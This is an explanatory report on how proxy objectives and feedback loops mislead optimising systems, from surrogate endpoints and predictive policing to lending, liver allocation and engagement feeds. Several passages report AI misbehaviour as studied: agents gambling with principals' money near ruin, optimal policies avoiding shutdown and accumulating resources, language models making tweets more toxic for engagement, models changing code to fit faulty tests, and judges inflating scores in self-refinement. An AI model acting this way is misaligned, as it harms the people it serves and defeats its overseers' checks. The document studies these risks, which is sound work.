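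Some invented figures show how this is possible. Suppose 30 per cent of patients have arrhythmias, and 10 per cent of them die, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so that 4.4 per cent die overall. A drug that cuts the share with arrhythmias to 10 per cent should reduce deaths to 2.8 per cent. But if the drug also kills 3 per cent of patients in some other way, the total rises to 5.8 per cent, even though arrhythmias still predict death as they did before. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls the drug's separate effect on deaths a direct treatment effect, and gives long-term toxicity as an example.

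Following these patients for longer would reveal the problem only if somebody counted deaths. A count of arrhythmias would keep looking good, partly because patients who died would no longer add to it.

Hsiao and colleagues propose ways to estimate the risk in advance. They combine an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome with a new study that measured only the surrogate. They then estimate how likely the new treatment is to do harm, allowing the relationship between surrogate and outcome to drift from what the earlier study found. Their methods assess one treatment at a time. An AI system that searches thousands of actions for the one that moves the surrogate most is probably more likely to find one with a harmful direct effect.

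### Treating a means as an end

A proxy objective that includes the real goal can still fail if it also rewards a step toward that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this with a three-state example.

An agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each step it tries to leave, it has a 1 per cent chance of reaching an intermediate state, which has a true reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a true reward of 20. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns the agent 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

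Suppose the designer gives the agent a proxy reward of 1 in the intermediate state, since reaching it is progress, and leaves the other rewards correct.

| What the agent does | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes and starts again | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

Because the designer added a small bonus for progress, an agent that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst it can do.

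Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation. It confuses the reward r of a state, which is what the state is worth in itself, with its value V\*, which is how promising the future looks from there if the agent acts as well as possible. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*,

where c is positive and β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only change the scale, and β is the degree of conflation. In the example, if the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 18.6 and the goal 19.8. The intermediate state therefore has the lowest reward but almost the highest value, so mixing in a little value raises its proxy reward sharply. A proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10. Staying already beats finishing once that reward passes about 0.2, which takes a β of only about 0.06.

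By Theorem 1, no fixed amount of conflation is small enough to be safe in this kind of world. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. For instance, with a goal worth 1,000 and a 0.01 per cent chance of leaving, a β of about 0.0011 would be enough to cause this.

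The agent's objective in the theorem is its average reward over an unlimited future, so short-sightedness is not the cause, and a shorter horizon would help. With the same rewards and a 1 per cent chance of leaving, an agent that discounts future rewards finishes as long as its effective horizon is below about 24 steps, because the 20 points are then worth more than the single points it would collect by staying. At longer horizons, the single points are worth more.

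### Where conflation comes from and when it matters

Designers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards than from one that comes at the end. Conflation can also occur when a system learns its reward from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A standard method of reward learning assumes that people choose between short sequences of events by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider what is likely to follow, and the method compares single steps, the conflation is complete and the method learns V\* instead of r, even with unlimited data.

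Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite. An agent with a learned reward was playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which learns that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and the rewards stop, so the therapist may earn the most reward by coaxing out one-minute successes indefinitely.

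The result depends on two conditions:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

If the first condition fails, the problem can disappear. For example, if the chance of leaving the common state rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, a round takes 12 steps instead of 102. Finishing then earns 1.75 per step under the proxy, so the agent finishes. Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a general version to later work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

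Money is a natural candidate because it can be used for so many things. In a hypothetical example, a charity spends years raising money, holds a full building fund for a while, opens a clinic, and starts again. The full fund doesn't help patients, and managing it costs something. If the AI system in charge gets a little credit for every month the balance is high, it may score best by never building. The charity meets both conditions, since it can rarely afford to open a clinic but can keep the fund full for as long as it likes. A charity that pays for a few operations each week probably doesn't meet the first condition, because it can reach its goal all the time.

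*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, introduces the subject with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The notes contrast this with chess, where a designer can reward only wins, and protecting a queen matters only because it helps to win. Businesses rarely have a comparable final outcome that a designer could reward alone.

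### Running out of money

The agents discussed so far could continue indefinitely. A business that runs out of money has to stop, and this changes the effect of planning further ahead. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a budget that rises with its gains and falls with its losses. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. Losses beyond the budget don't affect the agent, so with a budget b, an outcome worth R counts for it as the larger of R and −b.

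The cap on losses encourages gambling because someone else bears the worst losses, while the threat of stopping encourages caution because a ruined agent loses all its future gains. Those gains are larger when more time remains, so the agent tends to be cautious over long horizons and to gamble over short ones, at least when the budget is low. With a large enough budget, neither rule matters, and the agent picks the action with the best average result.

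In one game, a player has $1 and a choice of two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. With ten rounds to play, an agent that counts losses only up to its own dollar should choose silver, which guarantees a gain of $10, because starting with gold would be worth an average of $9 to it.

With three rounds to play, the same agent does best by starting with gold. Its best plan is worth about $5.88 to it, compared with $3 from silver. But a principal who has to cover the debts gains only $0.25 on average from that plan, and would have preferred silver in both games.

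An agent's horizon can be shorter than its principal's because the designer chose a short one to save computation, or because the contract ends in three months while the business continues. An agent near the end of its horizon and low on funds has reason to take risks that its principal would refuse. Raising the penalty for a disaster doesn't help, because the agent already ignores any loss larger than its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the principal has to make a safer action more rewarding instead, which works only if some available action cannot lead to the disaster.

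Extending the horizon can also reduce what an agent earns. An agent with little money and a long future may turn down favorable bets to survive. In simulations, agents in this position earned much less than they would have by choosing the action with the best average result.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models current in early 2025 on the coin game. Three models trained to reason at length chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. The other two chose silver in both. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models chose silver in the three-round game too. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, not a statistical result. The prompt asked for the highest expected return and did not say who would pay a debt, so the models that chose gold may have just followed the rules as written.

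### Do far-sighted systems gather resources?

An agent that protects its budget because it needs money for everything else is an example of instrumental convergence. Some means, such as money, information and staying switched on, are useful for a wide range of ends, so a system that plans far ahead may pursue them whatever its objective is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

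"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best score an agent could achieve from that state onwards. Having more options increases power. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the long run counts. If the agent is stuck in one state, its power is ½, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and then stay in one, its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

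A small case shows why optimal agents tend to choose power. If an agent goes left, it ends up in state A. If it goes right, it can choose between B and C. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and in four of them the best state is B or C, so the agent should go right. Theorem 6.13 generalises this for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

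Being switched off is usually a single state with no exits, so for most reward functions these agents do better by avoiding it. This argument depends on the horizon, because an agent with a γ of 0 considers only the next state's reward and gains nothing from having further options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

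The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Real systems are rarely optimal and observe only part of their surroundings. Even within the model, the action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and the alternative leads to one with ⅔, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

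In the theorem, "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, but designers don't pick objectives at random from those rearrangements. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither this theorem nor the informal arguments establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support predictions of human disempowerment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) adds that agents with different goals may well adopt different means.

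Economic objectives are a special case because they are inherently tied to resources. In a version of the factory example where the machinery lasts forever and half the system's effort can enlarge the stock by 10 per cent a year, expansion is worthwhile once the system's effective horizon exceeds six years, and the system then expands every year. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about random goals. A horizon long enough to make a system maintain its machinery can also make it acquire more.

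Whether that harms anyone depends on where the resources come from. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, in a group of friends who will each agree to any pizza topping, everybody has complete power over the order. But a firm that takes more land, water or market share usually leaves less for others.

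Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence argument in a more general model of decisions. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with unknown goals tend to prefer more power under several measures based on this idea. But he also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes worthless wants the power to bring about a few successes. When an agent must choose between these two kinds of power, nobody can predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

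The prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total control, because such control serves almost any goal. It is much weaker for an agent that has many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and closes off other options.

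## How do small allocation errors grow through feedback?

A small error grows when a system's decisions change the data or conditions that its later decisions depend on. Its decisions can change the records it learns from, the condition of the people it serves, and what those people want.

### Records that follow the patrols

Some American police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols. One program, PredPol, is based on a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in that area for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Residents report some crimes and patrols discover others, but patrols can only discover crime where they go. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays one explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better: seismographs are everywhere, so the records don't depend on where anyone chose to look.

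*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrol allocation as drawing balls from an urn. A city has two districts, and the urn holds one ball for each past record, red for the first district and black for the second. Each day the police draw a ball, send a patrol to that district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

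Suppose patrols find an incident on 12 per cent of visits to the first district and 10 per cent of visits to the second, and each district starts with 10 records. If patrols should match crime, the first district should get 12/22 of them, or about 55 per cent. It starts with half, and its records grow slightly faster because its rate is higher. The extra records bring extra patrols, which find more incidents, so the small difference in rates compounds every round. On the average path, when the first district has n₁ records, the second has 10 × (n₁/10)^(5/6).

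| Records, first district | Records, second district | First district's share of patrols | Visits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 68 | 59% | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 3,160 | 76% | 115,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 147,000 | 87% | 9.8 million |

Ensign and colleagues prove that the share eventually approaches 100 per cent whenever the rates differ, even if they are 11 and 10 per cent.

The drift in this example is slow, and a force that made 100 visits a day would take about three years to reach 76 per cent and more than 250 years to reach 87 per cent. Real software may drift faster because it gives old records less weight or drops them. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, by giving each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending every patrol to the district with the most past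 records. Estimated drug use justified sending that district 57 per cent of patrols when the alternative was the second-busiest district.

Early luck can also distort the shares. If the two districts have identical crime rates and start with 10 records each, the first district's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 10. In about 37 per cent of such cities, one district ends up with more than 60 per cent of the patrols. Later data cannot correct this, because each district's records grow in proportion to the patrols it gets.

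The clinic would have a similar problem if its system allocated money by recorded need. Staff find diabetes by testing people, so a service that lost funding would test fewer people and record fewer of the cases that would justify restoring the money.

### What damps the loop

Independent measurement greatly reduces the error. Residents, for example, report crimes regardless of where the patrol is. If their reports count as much as patrol discoveries, and both follow the true rates, the first district's share of records settles at 57 per cent, close to the correct 55. If their reports count only a tenth as much, the share settles at 71 per cent.

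Residents' reports also have gaps. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. The software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the police keep each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If the first district gets 76 per cent of patrols, the police keep 24 per cent of the incidents found there and 76 per cent of those found in the second. The expected number of new records per visit is then 0.76 × 0.12 × 0.24 for the first district and 0.24 × 0.10 × 0.76 for the second. The shares of patrols cancel, leaving a ratio of 12 to 10.

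A police force can apply this filter to its data without altering the software. In simulations of PredPol itself, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right answer. However, the filter discards at least half of the discovered records on average, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work if patrols don't discover crime at its true rate.

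Exploration also limits the drift. Suppose the police send a fifth of their patrols to a district picked at random. If the software still learns from every record, the first district's share of patrols settles at about 66 per cent. If it learns only from the random patrols, its estimate settles at the correct 55 per cent, but it learns from only a fifth of the data.

In the urn model, each extra patrol also finds as much as the last, which seems unlikely when several officers cover the same streets. If quadrupling a district's patrols only doubled the number of incidents they found, the first district's share would settle at 59 per cent. Diminishing returns therefore stop the runaway growth but leave some of the error.

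More detailed tests have had mixed results. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with the older practice of sending officers to areas with many past crimes. Both developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the extra officers went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in an earlier study of Oakland.

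Semsar and colleagues also discuss a field trial in which human analysts chose the hotspots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The trial did not track where patrols became concentrated after long use, so it provides little evidence about the feedback loop. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for simulating such effects before release, notes that a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction could be enough to start the loop.

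### Loans that change the borrowers

With loans, the decision changes the people as well as the records. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose borrowers gain credit score when they repay and lose it when they default. In their simulation a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

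75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only when ρ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a ρ above 80 per cent to make a profit.

Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank doesn't lower any group's average credit score if the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers need to avoid an expected drop in their scores. Such a bank still refuses some people whom a loan would help. Profit doesn't include borrowers' welfare, but in this case both depend on repayment. A lender that earned enough from late fees to profit from bad loans would not meet the condition.

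The harm can come from a rule meant to protect a disadvantaged group. One such rule, demographic parity, requires the bank to lend to the same proportion of each group. Suppose that in the smaller group, 20 per cent of people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 per cent have a 70 per cent chance and the rest have a 40 per cent chance. In the larger group, 80 per cent have a 90 per cent chance and the rest have a 40 per cent chance. The bank always lends to the safest applicants first.

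| Share of the smaller group given loans | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's choice without the rule) | +10.5 |
| 50% (best for the group) | +12.75 |
| 71% | 0 |
| 80% | −5.25 |

Requiring a common rate can help or hurt the smaller group, depending on its share of applicants. If the group makes up 18 per cent of applicants, the bank's most profitable common rate is 80 per cent. At that rate, the profit from the larger group outweighs the losses on bad loans to the smaller one, whose average score falls. If the smaller group makes up 25 per cent, those losses matter more and the bank stops at 50 per cent, the best rate for that group.

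Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal lending rates among the people who would repay. In the 18 per cent case, it leads the bank to lend to 50 per cent of the smaller group, which avoids the harm. But Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can also lower a group's scores, and can even lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it pursued only profit.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested two fairness rules for lending, demographic parity and equal opportunity, on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. Black borrowers were the smaller group in the data. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much as that profit, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank lent more cautiously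 to everyone.

Feedback occurs when lenders use the new scores. People who defaulted on loans they were unlikely to repay now look riskier, so the next lender refuses more of them. Liu and colleagues model only one round of lending and assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so their results don't show how far scores would fall over repeated rounds.

Liu and colleagues also find that a rule that raises lending is more likely to help if the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay and so lends it too little. Where the bank can predict how loans affect borrowers, they suggest maximising the group's expected score directly, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, that means lending to 50 per cent of the smaller group if the limit allows it.

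Later work tries to build the delayed effect into the learning algorithm. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps the probability of returning a rule with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate the delayed impact from later data and feed it back as a reward. All of these approaches require measuring what happened to the people affected after the decision.

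### Changing what people want

Measuring people's later satisfaction doesn't solve the problem if the system can change what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of an agent by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the agent's actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one he sees scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning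 on engagement implicitly use this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

They also prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change permanently. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without changing the person, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon causes the change. But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive to influence people. Clickbait, for example, wins clicks today but loses users' trust later, so a system with a longer horizon may avoid it.

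One natural response, judging everything by what Bob wanted at the start, has two problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he begins to change his mind. Original preferences can also lead a person into a life they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that follows his original preferences would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

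Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the person's final judgement, the preferences they would have developed without the system, and a single set of preferences that the designer considers correct. Each objective either allows influence that seems wrong or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

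We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. If the system showed Bob exercise classes instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe him learning to enjoy a healthier life. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

### Changing who is served

A system can also raise its score by changing which people it serves. A clinic judged by the share of its patients who recover could improve that figure by making its sickest patients go elsewhere. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this with news recommenders scored on how accurately they predict clicks. Besides learning to predict its readers better, a recommender can raise its score by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

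A designer might try to prevent this by rewarding only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues show that this can fail when another process selects among versions of the system. In one test, an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated. Copies that had cooperated a step earlier had higher scores when they were compared, so they were more likely to survive. A company that tries several versions of a product and keeps those with the best monthly figures may create a similar pressure, even if each version optimises only the next click.

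In the news simulation, selection among 20 copies of the recommender made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so tests of less capable ones would not have revealed it. Because Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, it can show that selection exploits such reactions but not how strong they are among real readers.

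They also tried moving each copy to a different group of users at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Refining text against a live score

A language model can enter a feedback loop without any further training. It writes something, receives a score, and tries again with the earlier attempts still in its prompt. If this process raises the score but makes the result worse in a way the score doesn't measure, researchers call it in-context reward hacking.

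In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four models repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and measured whether the tweets became more toxic over each run.

| Model | Runs in which toxicity grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% |

If toxicity drifted at random, it would grow in about half the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence on its own. The engagement scores came from a language model instead of real users. Wan and colleagues also gave the models tasks with simulated software tools, and the models adjusted their approach as they worked. In these tasks, a GPT-4 judge found unsafe behaviour in 22 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

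These models date from 2022 to 2024, but the problem persists. *COBALT* (2026) gave newer models faulty test results as they wrote code and found that even the latest often changed their code to fit the faulty tests.

An essay-editing experiment helps separate the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of a poor judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model both revise and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people rated each version using the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. But when the same model judged the essays without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

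The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. It was smaller with GPT-4, whose later essays the human raters also scored higher. So for this task, a fresh copy of the same judge was independent enough to expose most of the error.

Training a model on an audience's reactions makes changes in its behaviour last beyond one conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. After one form of training, Qwen3-8B won 57.5 per cent of social media comparisons against its original version, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B also became more popular on the same task, but its share of posts with disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Harmful behaviour increased in all the other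 measures they reported, often from a low base, so it seems to be a common but not inevitable result of this training.

Tests with real users can reveal errors that simulated users cannot. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that developers repeatedly tuned for engagement after release. At version 12, a reward model trained on user data scored the new version higher in more than 70 per cent of comparisons, but live tests showed that engagement had fallen. The developers adopted stricter limits on training, and later versions increased engagement again. The live tests corrected a bad estimate of engagement, but the developers continued to tune the models for engagement.

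## What have allocation systems in real use shown?

Studies of allocation systems in real use have found wide gaps between what the systems measure and what people value. In three well-documented cases, the measures were health care spending, five-year survival and engagement with posts. The evidence is much weaker on how much harm these gaps caused and whether that harm grew over time.

### Health cost as a stand-in for need

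American health systems run care management programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

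The product uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of their care over the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients whose predicted cost was above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Cost is a reasonable target because the programme is partly meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more, but it omits illness that nobody has paid to treat.

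Outside auditors can usually see only a product's results. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, its objective and the patients' medical records. They found little wrong with the predictions of cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But patients with the same score differed in health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

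The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the likely reasons include poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and distrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity.

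The study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5 per cent. This procedure never replaces a White patient with a sicker White patient, so a simple ranking by health would probably bring the share of Black patients to less than 46.5 per cent.

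In a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the software predicts. They trained three new models in the same way and compared the patients each one ranked in the top 3 per cent.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
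| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This approach also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which would matter to a health system that mainly wanted to save money. Predicting avoidable cost, which counts only emergency visits and hospital stays, is a compromise between the two.

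All three models predicted one year ahead. Black patients already had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and neglected disease tends to become expensive later. Cost over ten years might therefore track need more closely, but the study did not test this.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This test used existing data, and Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

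*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national test largely resolves the concern about relying on a single centre. Other products may well have the same problem, since the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used ones by how accurately they predicted cost. But each would need its own audit, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that researchers had not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

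### Livers and the five-year window

Until 2018, the local transplant centre in the UK received the first offer of a donated liver, and its doctors gave it to the sickest suitable patient. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who had died of brain injuries. For each liver, software ranks most of the adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as

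score = (estimated five-year survival with this liver) − (estimated five-year survival on the waiting list).

The score has a five-year horizon and no discounting, so it counts every day of survival within five years equally and ignores any survival after that. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how this counts against the young. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live for about 4.5 of those years. Expected survival with a transplant therefore hardly varies, and the ranking depends mainly on how long patients would survive without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their ranking.

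Some invented figures show the effect:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without it | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1 | 2 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 25 | 9 |

The omitted attribute is life after the fifth year. The developers chose five years because their follow-up data went no further. A patient group warned in 2015 that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients.

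The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis who had learned of the score by accident. She discovered the effect of age through an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

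After the score came into use, livers shifted from younger patients to older ones, mortality evened out across age groups, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) starts from these changes and models how age affects priority. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that under the old system, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap later grew to 156 days. Since part of the gap existed before the score, the score is not responsible for all of it.

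The transplant service replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives, BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Early evidence supports the claim that it saves lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen.

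Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Whether the five-year limit is a mistake depends on the purpose of the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals: treating the sickest first, getting the most years from each liver, and giving each liver to the person whose life it would extend the most. The service chose the third, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years gained and fewer deaths on the waiting list as expected results. A score that mostly measures urgency works reasonably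 well for preventing deaths on the list, but it leaves out most of the life-years a young patient stands to gain. Counting a whole lifetime would include those years, but in the example above it would put the 30-year-old ahead of someone closer to death.

The score also predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, which was an error rather than a defensible choice between goals. As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the developers used separate models for the two groups, based on different data. The service updated its estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

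A formal review of the scheme followed. In April 2025 a group of charities asked the service to have the algorithm peer reviewed and to explain it openly. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in the twenties or thirties, published their joint statement as *NLOS Review* (2025). In September it responded to the draft review in *NLOS: Our Response to the Review*. The draft recommended a way for patients to appeal and a simpler score based on need, which would include measures of quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. The draft also found that the service had failed to make some agreed changes for more than five years.

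A score based on need would resolve the mismatch because maximising life-years would no longer be the scheme's goal. In late 2025 statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still working on changes arising from the review, and in July 2026 the service still described the Transplant Benefit Score as in use.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies want to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that this goal doesn't determine which post to show next, so companies predict engagement instead. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes. These predictions omit whether users want to see such posts when they stop to think about it.

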